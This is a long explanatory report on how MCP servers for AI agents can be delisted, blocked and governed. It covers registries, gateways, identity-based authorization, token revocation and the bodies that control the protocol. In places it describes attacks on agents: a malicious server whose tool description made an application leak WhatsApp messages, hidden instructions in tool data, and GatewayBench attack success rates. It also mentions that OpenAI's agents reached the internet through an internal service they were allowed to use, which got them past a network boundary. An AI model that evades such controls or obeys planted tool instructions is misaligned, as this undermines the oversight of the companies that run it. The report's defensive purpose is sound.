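The company announces an update by publishing a new version of its entry, because it can't edit the old one. A local copy may stay on the old version until the application downloads the new one. The company can change a remote server for everyone at once, whether or not it updates the entry.

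The effect of a removal depends on who carries it out:

| Who acts | New users | People with a local copy | People with the remote address saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A registry removes the listing | Must find the server elsewhere | Keep access | Keep access |
| npm removes the package | Can't download it from npm | Keep access until they need to download it again | Keep access |
| The host shuts down the remote server | Find a dead address | Keep access | Lose access |
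| The AI application blocks the server | Can't use it in that application | Lose it in that application | Lose it in that application |
| The calendar service withdraws the login | Can't reach a calendar | Can't reach a calendar | Can't reach a calendar |

Only the calendar service's refusal would also stop an agent that skips MCP and uses the same login to call the calendar's API directly.

### Who can remove an entry, and on what grounds

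Catalogues differ in how readily their operators remove a server and whether any software acts on the removal. The table compares the official registry, the reviewed directories in Claude and ChatGPT, and the lists that companies can keep for two coding agents, GitHub Copilot and Amp.

| Catalogue | Who can remove a server | Grounds | Effect on current users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Its maintainers | Illegal content, malware, spam or a server that doesn't work | None, unless their application acts on the removal |
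| Claude's directory | Anthropic | Any reason | The directory terms don't specify |
| ChatGPT's directory | OpenAI | Breaking its rules | The directory rules don't specify |
| Company list for Copilot | The company | Any reason | Supported Copilot products refuse to run the server |
| Company registry for Amp | The company | Any reason | Amp refuses to start the server |

The official MCP Registry's maintainers leave buggy servers listed, even those with known security vulnerabilities. Under the registry's moderation policy, users should "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers rely on npm and similar sites to check the packages, and on other catalogues to be more selective. When they remove a server, they normally change its status to "deleted" but leave its details available to other software. A marketplace that copied the entry can then drop it or keep it. Under a design note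 mirrored on GitCode, publishers could also mark their own entries as deleted and reverse the change.

Anthropic has much more freedom. The Anthropic directory terms let it remove software at any time, without liability to the developer. It reviews software before and after listing it, though it isn't obliged to monitor what it lists. The separate Anthropic directory policy also excludes software that transfers money unless Anthropic has given written permission. The shop's refund server would probably need that permission to be listed.

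OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* similarly ban plugins that transfer money. But customers on some ChatGPT plans can connect their own servers without listing them publicly. These bans also don't apply to other applications, so a person can connect a payment server to any application that accepts unlisted servers.

Both companies control the applications that connect to the servers, so they could block a removed server for existing users too. Removing a server from the directory and blocking it in the application would be much more effective than removing it from the official registry.

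A company can already restrict which tools its own staff use, though some methods are easy to evade. With Copilot, a company can set up a private registry and allow only the servers in it. But GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* explains that Copilot matches servers by name or ID, so an employee can get around the rule by editing a settings file.

In August 2026, GitHub released a stricter method, described in *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026). A company can approve or ban a remote server by its web address and a local one by the exact command that starts it. Copilot blocks a server if the settings are malformed or it can't verify them, and employees can't override the list. At release, the method covered the Copilot app, its command-line program and VS Code. It would not cover a different company's coding agent on the same laptop.

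With Amp, a company can use its registry to block copies of a server that people have already installed. According to Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist*, the machine that starts a server first checks it against the company's registry. If the company removes the calendar server from the list, Amp won't start it the next time, even though the package is still on the employee's computer. But Amp also blocks every server if it can't reach the registry, so an outage could unintentionally disconnect an agent from all its MCP tools.

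### What approving a server once covers

Companies usually approve a server based on what it offers that day. Obada Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server*, the August 2026 census of the official registry's 21,643 servers, also measured how often entries change afterwards. Of those servers, 8,900 had more than one published version. Kraishan compared the description, packages and remote addresses in each version with those in the next, for a total of 37,160 pairs.

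| What changed between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Anything in the description, packages or addresses | 51.1% |
| Meaning or destination, while the identifiers stayed the same ("silent" change) | 40.6% |
| The host of the remote address, under the same server name | 4.2% (370 servers) |

Most of the silent changes were rewritten descriptions, and many were probably harmless corrections. The 370 changes of host matter more, because an application could end up sending a company's data to a machine that nobody at the company had approved. Kraishan doesn't claim that the moves were malicious and expects most to be routine, but neither the registry nor an application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The denominator of the 4.2% also includes servers with no remote address, so the share among servers that have one must be higher.

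These percentages leave out the 12,743 servers with only one version. With those included, about 21% of all servers in the registry had changed what they advertise. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) also found that about three-quarters of entries never changed over 89 days ending in July 2026, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, but at that rate a company with 50 approved servers should expect about six of their entries to change in a month.

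Checking an entry whenever its description changes works better than trying to save effort by rechecking only the servers that have changed most often, because software can detect the change automatically. Bharti tested the second approach using the registry's short descriptions. Rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most often would have caught only about 20% of later description changes among servers already in the catalogue, and none among new arrivals.

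Neither study could detect changes to a server's tools, because the registry doesn't record them. The calendar company could add a `delete_calendar` tool to its remote server without changing its registry entry. The registry data therefore probably understates how often an approved server gains a new capability.

Whether an approval covers later versions of a tool depends on what the company approved. Amp matches a local package by name, not version, so one approval covers every future version. With Copilot, a company can approve a start command that includes a version number. Each new version then needs its own approval, so employees have to wait for security fixes. Approval of a remote address covers whatever the operator later puts there.

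OpenAI deals with part of this problem by scanning the remote servers listed in its directory every day, according to its *Upload and submit your plugin*. If the calendar server gained a tool for deleting calendars, ChatGPT users couldn't use that tool until OpenAI approved it. If the description of an existing tool changed and OpenAI held the update, ChatGPT would keep using the approved description. Developers have to contact OpenAI support to move a server to a new address.

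These checks can't reveal everything a tool does, because its code runs on the developer's machine. The developer could keep the approved description of `search_events` and change the code to also store every user's appointments. Kraishan recommends that registries record each version's tools and that applications ask for consent again when a server moves to another host. Kraishan also recommends that applications check a local package's digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the code.

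### The malicious Postmark email server

A developer unconnected to Postmark published the unofficial `postmark-mcp` server on npm, using code copied from Postmark's legitimate MCP server of the same name on GitHub. The first 15 versions did not copy users' emails, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The copied messages could include invoices and password-reset links. The security company Koi discovered the copying in September 2025.

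ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to September 17 and reports that the package was downloaded over 1,643 times before its removal. Koi estimated that about 300 organizations were using it, guessing that 20% of weekly downloads were in active use. Koi sells a product that blocks such packages, so it had an interest in showing that the damage was large.

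When Koi contacted the developer, the package disappeared from npm. This stopped new downloads, but installed copies kept sending emails to the attacker. Each user had to uninstall the package and replace any passwords or keys that had appeared in an email. Download counts don't identify who runs a package, so nobody could be sure of reaching every user.

The checks that companies apply to MCP servers would have had mixed results:

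- Approval by package name would have let version 1.0.16 through, because the name hadn't changed.
- A record of the server's tools probably wouldn't have helped either, since the new line was in the code and not in a tool's description.
- A check on the package's fingerprint would have flagged a new version, but somebody would still have had to read the code to find the extra line.
- OpenAI's rule against unofficial connectors would have been the simplest defence, because it could have excluded the package before the developer turned dishonest.

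Postmark was probably in the best position to stop the copies still running. The messages went out through its service, so it could have refused to deliver anything to the attacker's address or revoked the keys of affected customers.

An application can also uninstall a tool, not just refuse to start it. Microsoft removed a colour theme with nearly four million installations from the VS Code marketplace after researchers reported suspicious code. SC Media's *VS Code theme with nearly 4M installs removed* reports that VS Code then uninstalled the theme automatically. AI applications could do the same with local MCP servers they installed themselves.

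Even this method works only for people who use the company's own application. Microsoft also removed two malicious extensions, which stole programmers' code, from its marketplace. According to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious VS Code Extensions Steal Code From 17K Developers*, both remained available on OpenVSX, a separate marketplace that serves editors such as Cursor and Windsurf. An MCP server that one directory bans can likewise remain available in another.

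### Who hosts remote servers, and who can inspect them

A local copy of a tool can remain after the tool is removed from npm, but a remote server stops when its host shuts it down. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) found that 76 of 179 remote server addresses were reachable, and that 65 of those 76 were on Cloudflare's network. Squaring each network's share and adding the results gives a concentration score of 0.736, where 1 would mean that every server was on a single network. Under the US competition guidelines that Sohail uses, a market that scores above 0.25 is highly concentrated.

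Cloudflare could therefore have taken most of the sample offline, deliberately or through a fault. But the figure doesn't describe MCP as a whole, because the sample drew heavily on one marketplace. Sohail tried 150 servers from Smithery and only 29 from the official registry. Of the 76 reachable servers, 56 came from Smithery, all on Smithery's web domain.

If Cloudflare carries that whole domain, it carries only nine of the other 20 servers. The same calculation for those 20 gives

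(9/20)² + 3 × (3/20)² + 2 × (1/20)² = 0.275,

which is barely above the threshold. Twenty servers are also far too few to represent a registry that now lists thousands. Sohail gives the date of measurement as June 2025, although the earliest records Kraishan found in the official registry are from September 2025. Whichever date is right, the registry has grown so much since that somebody would need to repeat the study to know how concentrated hosting is today.

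If the calendar company loses its host but owns its web domain, it can move the server to another host and keep the same address, so its users may notice only a short interruption. A developer who uses Smithery's domain would lose the address if Smithery removed the server, and would have to find a new one and get every user to save it. Smithery may therefore have more control over these servers than Cloudflare does, even though Cloudflare has the larger share of the sample.

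Removing a harmful server also depends on somebody discovering the harm. Of the 76 reachable servers, 63 (82.9%) required a login before listing their tools. Sohail could scan the tools of only seven servers, and found nothing malicious. A login protects users' data, but it also stops outside inspectors from checking the tool descriptions for planted instructions. This obstacle may be smaller elsewhere, since Zhou's much larger survey found many more servers open to anyone.

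Anthropic and OpenAI require developers to supply a test account before they will list a server, so they can log in and test it. An independent researcher can't require one, and the official registry's maintainers can't easily do so while they accept almost every server and have little time for moderation. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore better placed than outsiders to find a reason to remove a server.

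Dead listings create a different risk. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OX Security checked 5,095 host names from three public registries and found that over 2% no longer led anywhere. Some of the names were for sale. A buyer could put a malicious server at the old address, and any application that had saved it might connect. Deleting the listing would protect new users, but existing users would be safe only if their applications also deleted the saved address.

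### What happened when app stores removed apps

TikTok provides a clear test of delisting because in January 2025 it disappeared from Apple's US app store and stopped working in the US at almost the same time, but the listing and the service returned at different times. A law that took effect on January 19 banned American companies from supporting the app while the Chinese company ByteDance controlled it, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. According to Apple's notice, reproduced by iClarified, people could keep installed copies but couldn't update the app or download it again.

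Those copies stopped working too, but only because TikTok had switched off its own service, according to MacRumors' *Apple Removes TikTok From App Store on iPhones and iPads* (2025). MacRumors' *TikTok is working again* (2025) reports that the service returned on January 19, while the app was still missing from Apple's store. OPB's *TikTok is back on the Apple and Google app stores* (2025) reports that the stores restored the app nearly a month after the ban began. For most of that time, people could use installed copies of an app that nobody could newly download.

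Apple's removal of ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, had a similar result in October 2025. The Daily Herald's *Apple removes apps that allow anonymous reporting of ICE agent sightings* reports that people who already had the app should still have been able to use it. Its developer had claimed over a million users. Apple told the developer that the app contained "objectionable content", while the developer blamed pressure from the Trump administration.

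Delisting is probably even weaker for MCP. Most iPhone users have no easy way to install an app from outside Apple's store, but many AI applications let a user type in a server's address. A delisted phone app also stops receiving updates and may eventually break, while the operator of a delisted remote server can keep updating it.

### How left-pad made packages harder to withdraw

Withdrawing a tool can also harm people who never chose it directly. In March 2016 npm gave the package name `kik` to the messaging company Kik after a dispute with Azer Koçulu, the programmer who had been using it. Koçulu responded by withdrawing 273 packages from npm. One of them, `left-pad`, was only about a dozen lines long, but thousands of projects used it, often through other packages.

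npm reported hundreds of failures a minute as projects tried to download the missing code. Another programmer published a working replacement within ten minutes, but some projects required the exact version that had been removed. npm took the unusual step of restoring that version from a backup. The disruption lasted two and a half hours.

The replacement didn't solve the problem because the other projects had specified which version they needed. MCP users face a similar trade-off. An application tied to one version of a server is safer from a malicious update, but it may stop working if that version disappears and the application needs to download it again.

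npm then made it harder for authors to withdraw their work. Under the rule that InfoQ (2016) summarizes, an author could freely remove a version for only 24 hours. After that, npm's staff would refuse if other packages depended on it. The npm policy now allows 72 hours for a new package that no others depend on. An older package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Authors who don't meet these conditions can attach a warning to the package but can't withdraw it.

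If Koi's figure of 1,500 weekly downloads was right, this rule should have stopped the developer of `postmark-mcp` from deleting the package on their own after the first 72 hours. Koi had also reported the package to npm, so npm may have played a part in the removal.

Left-pad led npm to limit what authors could withdraw on their own, but npm kept its power to remove dangerous code. Other package registries adopted similar limits afterwards. In guidance for registry operators, Denbraver (2025) argues that administrators should still be able to delete malicious or illegal packages, even when this breaks other people's software.

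The same could happen with MCP. If a popular server's sudden withdrawal left thousands of businesses unable to take orders, they might demand a notice period or a ban on withdrawing widely used servers. Such a rule would be harder to write than npm's, because npm can look up which packages depend on another, but no registry records which businesses depend on an MCP server. It would also be hard to enforce for a remote server, because the operator could keep the listing and switch off the machine.

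## Restricting access through gateways, identity and authorization

Anyone who has already saved a server's address can still use it after it is delisted. A company that routes its AI assistants' calls through a gateway can also block their calls to that server, often within seconds. But a gateway stops only the calls that pass through it, so an assistant that can connect another way may still reach the server.

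### One permitted call and one refused call

Suppose the shop gives its staff an AI assistant and runs an MCP server with two tools, `read_orders` and `issue_refund`. Support staff may look up orders, but only finance staff may issue refunds. A support employee asks the assistant to look up order 5530 and then refund it.

| Step | Looking up the order | Paying the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The employee signs in through the shop's login system | The same sign-in applies |
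| Token issue | The assistant gets a token, a temporary credential, for the order server | The same token applies |
| Gateway rule | Support staff may call `read_orders`, so the gateway forwards the call | Support staff may not call `issue_refund`, so the gateway refuses |
| Server permission | The server checks that this employee may see this order, then returns it | The call never reaches the server |
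| Log | The gateway and the server both record the call | Only the gateway can record the refusal |

If the refund tool had its own server, the login system could stop the employee earlier by refusing to issue a token for that server. The server's own permissions could still stop the refund if somebody forgot to write the gateway rule.

*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a company gateway that handles calls to dozens of MCP servers. The gateway checks whether a person may access a tool, and the system behind the tool checks which records that person may see. The gateway's rules can stay short because they don't have to repeat the permissions of every mailbox or database.

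This division fails if a server uses one shared account for everyone. If the shop's server logs in to the payment company with a single finance account, the payment company can't distinguish support staff from finance staff. In the system Kumar and colleagues describe, the gateway checks whether the employee may use the shared account before attaching its credential to the call. Automated jobs get credentials that never carry an employee's identity, so a nightly reporting job can't use that identity to read the employee's email.

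Security teams often care most about refused calls, but Nwodo and Garg (2026), in *Governance as Infrastructure*, warn that these leave no record unless the gateway logs them. According to *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), Cloudflare's gateway product logs the tool's name, the server's address, the user's email address and whether the call succeeded.

A simple access check adds very little delay. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports tests in which an access list added at most 0.1 milliseconds to a file-copying job that took about 2.3 milliseconds. A check that queries another computer will take longer. Nwodo and Garg expect teams to bypass any check that takes more than a few milliseconds, because a single task can require dozens of checks.

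### What a gateway can read in the headers

Before July 2026, a gateway had to parse the contents of each message to find out which tool the assistant was calling. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each customer to ten database queries a minute. Engineers usually said no, because such a rule took too much work to write and broke too easily. The new specification requires every remote tool call to carry the operation and the tool's name in its headers, which ordinary web gateways can already filter.

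A server can also ask clients to copy particular inputs into headers. If the shop's server did this with the refund amount in cents, a $40 refund would include these lines:

```http
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
Mcp-Param-Amount: 4000
```

The gateway could then block support staff from calling `issue_refund`, or block any refund above $100, without reading the message body. It would still have to decrypt the request, because HTTPS encrypts the headers too.

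The client writes these headers, so the shop can rely on them only if several checks are in place:

1. The gateway verifies the caller's token, because the headers don't prove who is calling.
2. The gateway checks the protocol version. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends rejecting requests in older versions, which don't require the headers to match the body. The database company pgEdge, for example, documents a server that checks the headers only on requests in the new format.
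3. The server compares the headers with the body and rejects any mismatch.
4. The gateway decodes encoded values. Clients encode names that contain characters such as the "ã" in São Paulo, and a rule that looks for the ordinary spelling would miss them.

*The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*, by the network-security company Tigera, argues that a gateway can safely refuse a call based on the headers alone. If the header names a forbidden tool, either the header is accurate or the server would have rejected the call anyway because the header didn't match the body. But before allowing a sensitive call, the gateway should read the body too, in case the server doesn't check that the two match. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers also warns against trusting inputs copied into them when making security decisions, since a model or a malicious client may have chosen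 those inputs.

Some tools do so many things that their names don't show whether a call would change anything. The test system in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a tool that accepts any command for Amazon's cloud, so its gateway has to read each command to determine whether it would make changes. For other MCP tools, the gateway relies on each tool's own read-only label and treats unlabelled tools as able to make changes. This default is cautious, but a server's operator can still deliberately mislabel a tool as read-only.

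The headers also apply only to remote MCP servers, so they don't help a gateway judge calls to local servers or A2A requests.

### Letting the login system choose the servers

Normally each employee authorizes each MCP server separately, so a company may not know which servers its staff have connected. Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), an optional MCP extension, moves this authorization to the company's identity provider, the system employees use to sign in to their work accounts. Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* on June 18 that the extension was stable.

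Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* sets out the steps. For the shop's order server, they would be:

1. The employee signs in to the AI application through the shop's identity provider.
2. The application asks the identity provider for permission to use the order server.
3. The identity provider checks the shop's policy, such as whether the employee belongs to the support group.
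4. If the policy allows it, the identity provider returns a signed grant.
5. The application exchanges the grant for an access token from the order server's own login service, then calls the server with that token.

If the policy doesn't allow access, the application gets an error in step 4 and never receives a token for that server. The employee sees no consent screen in either case. If the employee later moves from support to finance, the shop changes their group membership, which also changes the permitted servers.

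EMA mainly controls which servers an employee may use. A grant can also limit what the token permits, but enforcing a rule about one tool, such as the refund rule, usually still requires a gateway or a check on the server.

Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes a setting that makes a connector work only through the identity provider, which stops employees from linking a personal account to a work tool. Without the setting, an employee could still authorize a connection outside the identity provider.

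The Model Context Protocol group that coordinates adoption says the EMA extension is useful only when the identity provider, the AI application and the server all support it. In June, Okta was the only supported identity provider. By August, Claude could use EMA with ten named services, including Slack, Notion and Figma, according to WorkOS, which sells login software. Those ten are about 1% of the servers in Claude's directory, but they include some of the most common workplace tools.

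### Taking access away

Suppose the shop discovers at 2:00 p.m. that someone is tricking the assistant into leaking customers' addresses, and it decides to cut the assistant off from the order server. There are four steps:

1. **Change the gateway rule.** The gateway checks every call, so it refuses the next one.
2. **Stop issuing tokens.** An administrator removes the server from the identity provider's policy, so no application can get a new grant.
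3. **Wait for old tokens to expire.** A copy of the assistant that doesn't go through the gateway can keep using a token it already has.
4. **Stop running tasks.** The server may still be working on jobs it accepted before 2:00.

Revoking access through the identity provider blocks new grants immediately, but the Model Context Protocol documentation describes revocation as a whole as immediate. In the steps above, the application doesn't check with the identity provider before each call, so it could keep using a token it already has. If access were revoked at 2:00, a one-hour token issued at 1:55 could work until 2:55, whereas five-minute tokens would expire by 2:05. Shorter lifetimes increase traffic, because an application in use for eight hours would need 96 five-minute tokens for each server instead of eight one-hour tokens. According to Anthropic, administrators who use EMA can shorten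 token lifetimes without making employees less productive, because checking access with the identity provider requires no effort from users.

A server can also check with a login service whether a token is still valid. To save time, it may store the answer and reuse it. Körbächer points out that a server that stores answers for 60 seconds will accept a revoked token for up to 60 seconds.

The US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), notes that the protocol's core specification doesn't require tokens to expire or say how to revoke them. A company therefore has to find out how each server handles token expiry and revocation before it needs to cut one off.

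Running tasks are the hardest to stop. The July 2026 release removed the request that listed a client's tasks because, as Nwodo and Garg explain, servers couldn't safely limit the list to the right caller without sessions. The shop therefore needs its own record of task identifiers. It also shouldn't block all the assistant's traffic at once, since that would block requests to cancel tasks. Instead, the gateway can use the method header to refuse `tools/call` and still let cancellations through.

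A server may also have its own permission to use another service. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of delegated authorization in 81 of the 119 servers they tested. Revoking the assistant's token doesn't revoke the server's permission, so an unfinished job could keep using the other service.

Without central control, a company has to withdraw access one server at a time. Before Kumar and colleagues' company had its gateway, removing a departing employee's access meant contacting every team that ran a server.

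### Approved lists and blocked lists

A gateway can allow only the tools on an approved list, or allow everything except the tools on a blocked list. The two differ most when a tool changes. If the order server's developer renames `issue_refund` to `refund_order`, a blocked list with the old name lets the new one through. An approved list refuses it, and finance staff can't pay refunds until somebody updates the list. Similarly, an encoded name that the gateway fails to decode gets past a blocked list but not an approved one.

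Approved lists are therefore safer against tools nobody has considered, but they need more upkeep. Kumar and colleagues' gateway originally accepted connections only from approved internet addresses, and staff had to update the list for every new AI vendor. The company is now replacing the list with private connections that vendors start, and the gateway still checks a token on every request.

A blocked list works well in an emergency, when a company knows which tool is harmful and wants everything else to keep running. The shop could keep an approved list for everyday use and a blocked list that overrides it.

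A gateway can also hide forbidden tools from the model. The proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) removes them from the tool list and then checks permissions again when a call arrives. The second check matters because a model can guess a hidden tool's name or get it from an attacker's instructions.

### Four places to refuse a call

A company can restrict calls in the AI application, at the gateway, on the server or on the network:

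| Place | What it can refuse | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Any call from that application, including calls to local servers | Other applications on the same computer |
| Gateway | Calls to any server behind it, by person and by tool | Calls that take another route |
| Server | Particular records or amounts, whichever MCP client is calling | Requests sent straight to the underlying service |
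| Network | Connections to unapproved destinations, whatever software makes them | Harmful requests to approved destinations, and work on local files |

The network control covers the most software, but the server has the most detailed information about a request. A network filter could stop an assistant from contacting an unknown website, but it usually couldn't tell a $40 refund from a $4,000 one sent to the same payment company.

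### How common the controls are and what they cost

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many organizations use MCP gateways. The closest figure in Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Financial Services 2026* (2026) comes from a December 2025 survey, in which 41% of respondents across industries said they enforce regulatory limits on where data may go. The share was 61% among financial firms, but only 3% of those firms used MCP in production, so many of the answers probably describe plans or trials. Stacklok also sells software for managing MCP servers.

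The loss of usefulness is better documented, at least for how gateways present tools. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways. Four show the model every available tool, and three make it search for the ones it needs. The first three rows below are from tests without irrelevant tools. Attacks are malicious instructions hidden in tools or in the data they return, and tokens in the last row are the small pieces of text a model processes.

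| Average result | Shows every tool | Makes the model search |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| Tasks completed with the weaker GPT-5.1 | 75.3% | 47.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded with GPT-5.4 | 47.2% | 30.9% |
| Tokens per turn with GPT-5.4 and 1,500 irrelevant tools | 233,300 | 12,600 |

With GPT-5.4, searching lowered task success by about two percentage points and prevented about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With 1,500 irrelevant tools, task success was slightly higher with the searching gateways (85.6%) than without searching (83.3%). The weaker model did much worse when it had to search. With one of the gateways, it completed only 23.3% of tasks, partly because it called tools that didn't exist. For models newer than GPT-5.4, searching probably lowers task success even less.

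Zheng and colleagues compared gateways with one another in their default settings, but didn't compare them with a system that had no gateway. Their results therefore don't measure how much work a company loses when a gateway refuses calls, which depends on the rules the company chooses.

Broad rules can block harmless work. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, a rule that limited an agent for the rest of a session after it read sensitive data prevented leaks, but also blocked an unrelated note and a legitimate copy to a private location. A rule that checks each call's destination could have allowed both, but somebody has to write it and keep it up to date.

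### How much a gateway misses

An invented example shows how much the other routes matter. Suppose a company's AI systems take 1,000 outside actions a day, and 80% of them pass through the gateway. The company blocks everything at the gateway, but the systems or their users complete half of the blocked actions another way. Then:

share of actions removed = share through the gateway × share of blocked actions not done another way

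= 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The gateway blocks 800 actions, but 400 of them happen anyway, along with the 200 that never passed through it. Blocking everything at the gateway therefore prevents only 40% of outside actions. The gateway's log would list 800 refusals and no successful calls, so the company might think it had cut off all access.

Under the same formula, the company could improve the result in these ways:

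| Share through the gateway | Blocked actions done another way | Actions removed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 10% | 72% |
| 95% | 10% | 85.5% |

Closing the other routes helps much more here than sending more traffic through the gateway. But the percentages give every action equal weight. The block may have worked well enough if the 600 remaining actions are web searches, but it has failed if they include the payments that worried the company.

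The other routes are mainly local servers and general network access, such as a command line that can contact any website. Kumar and colleagues report that the login technology was already mature and the hard part was getting every server team to use the gateway instead of its own login system.

A network boundary blocks many of these routes. The company can set its firewall to let the computers running its AI systems connect only to the gateway and the model provider. A script that tries to contact the payment company directly then fails, even if it has a valid login. Without the boundary, the gateway's rules apply only to software configured to use it.

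Agents can get past the boundary through the connections it permits. In July, OpenAI's agents got online through an internal service they were allowed to use. If a company offers a web browser through the gateway, agents could similarly use it to reach most of what the firewall blocks, so the company also has to restrict where the browser can go.

The NSA argues that MCP's risks aren't "isolated problems that can be patched at the interface or endpoint level". In one of its examples, researchers connected an AI application to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server at the same time. The malicious server's tool description led the application to reveal the user's messages, although nobody had broken into the trusted server. A gateway that checked each call separately might have detected only a permitted user calling a permitted tool.

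The agency therefore recommends controls throughout the deployment:

- a filter on outgoing connections that permits only particular addresses and types of request
- a restricted environment for each tool, without access to files or internal networks it doesn't need
- a log of every call, with its inputs and the identities involved
- regular scans for MCP servers that nobody approved, since servers can change the network ports they use

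It also advised caution with gateways that inspect MCP traffic, calling them limited and "still maturing". The new headers made such inspection easier two months later, but they don't affect the other routes. In January, an industry coalition took a similar view of the problem in OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), which describes nearly forty threats in twelve categories, from identity to network security.

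### Why the same controls spread access

Companies also adopt these controls because they make AI systems easier to connect. The original Model Context Protocol proposal for EMA aimed to give administrators control over which servers people use and to spare employees the work of connecting them. The Model Context Protocol blog's announcement of the stable version says that asking every user to authorize every server "keeps most of them switched off".

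Gateways have a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues' company gives its whole workforce one connector that reaches every server behind the gateway. The system in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) enforces access rules centrally, but it also translates between protocols so that agents can use older services that don't support MCP.

One of Anthropic's customers used EMA to connect 2,000 employees, who didn't have to take any extra steps. If each employee had ten connectors, the old method would have required up to 20,000 approvals. With EMA, an administrator makes ten decisions and can reverse them just as quickly. But if only 300 employees would have connected the tools themselves, reversing those decisions interrupts the work of 1,700 more people than it would have under the old method.

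## Who decides what agents may reach

A company can choose what its own gateway blocks, but its options depend partly on what information the protocol requires in every tool call. The people who write the protocols therefore influence which restrictions are practical, though they can't disconnect anyone's assistant. For example, MCP's maintainers made it easier to filter calls by tool name when they put that name in the headers. A2A has no equivalent.

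### Who can change MCP

Anyone can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in a public document called a Specification Enhancement Proposal. The core maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss proposals and vote on them. Under MCP's governance rules, two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. MCP's *Contributor Ladder* describes the lead role as held for life, with no promotion path into it.

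The lead maintainers of MCP are David Soria Parra, who co-created it at Anthropic, and Den Delimarsky, an Anthropic employee who took on the role in April 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. The six other core maintainers include employees of Amazon and OpenAI. Seats belong to individuals, not companies, so a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the seat. The Model Context Protocol documentation says this should "prevent capture by any single organization", but the rule allows one company to employ both lead maintainers.

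Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules. LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company, and two-thirds of the core maintainers must then agree. The core maintainers' vote is a weak check because the lead maintainers can remove them. PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, also has a lead maintainer for life, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

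Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's lead maintainers could favour their employer's models, block features that would help competitors, or refuse a security measure their employer dislikes. They don't claim that any of this has happened. Developers who objected could copy the specification and start a rival protocol, but it would need the backing of large companies that already support MCP.

### The AAIF's eight platinum members

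The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) hosts MCP but doesn't write its specification. The foundation's governing board controls its budget, and a technical committee reviews projects that want to join. Eight platinum members each have a seat on both: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The charter allows no more than eight platinum members, and the same companies have held the places since the foundation launched. The foundation's membership page lists platinum membership at $350,000 and marks it "Not Available".

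Other members have much less say than in similar Linux Foundation bodies. In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 new gold members and 79 new silver ones. Bucknall and colleagues set out the rules for allocating board seats in the AAIF, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) and the PyTorch Foundation. Those 97 companies would get these seats under each set of rules:

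| New members | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 gold | 1, shared with all other gold members | 3 | 6 |
| 79 silver | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Associate members of the Agentic AI Foundation have no vote or board seat. They include Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations*. Anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings, and the foundation says that members can propose and chair working groups. However, platinum members chaired all seven groups in an earlier foundation announcement.

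During a three-year startup period, platinum members that have contributed projects can veto charter amendments, new rules, new projects and any increase in the cap on platinum members. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this veto, so any one of them could keep the cap at eight. The foundation and the protocol also share leaders. One of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the technical committee, a core maintainer co-chairs it, and another core maintainer sits on both the committee and the board.

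### The IETF and the case for concentrated authority

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most of the internet's protocols, has no members. Anyone can join a working group, and the group's chairs decide when it has reached rough consensus, often by asking people to hum. A committee of ten contributors, drawn at random from those who take part regularly, appoints the IETF's leaders, who mostly serve two-year terms. Twenty eligible participants can petition to remove a leader, and another randomly chosen committee can then do so by a three-quarters majority.

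In practice, influence in the IETF is less evenly spread. Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of draft standards, and companies pay employees to take part full-time. Bucknall and colleagues show that a technical body can give its participants a way to remove its leaders, though they don't suggest that MCP copy the IETF.

They also acknowledge the main argument for MCP's structure, which is that a small group can put security first without waiting for a large one to agree. MCP's maintainers have revised its authorization rules quickly, which gives this argument some support.

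But a new rule helps only if others adopt it, and MCP's lead maintainers can't order a calendar company to update its server. Their employers have more influence over adoption because they run popular AI applications. If Claude and ChatGPT both stopped connecting to servers without a particular protection, most server operators would have a strong reason to add it.

### How Chrome narrowed ad blockers without banning them

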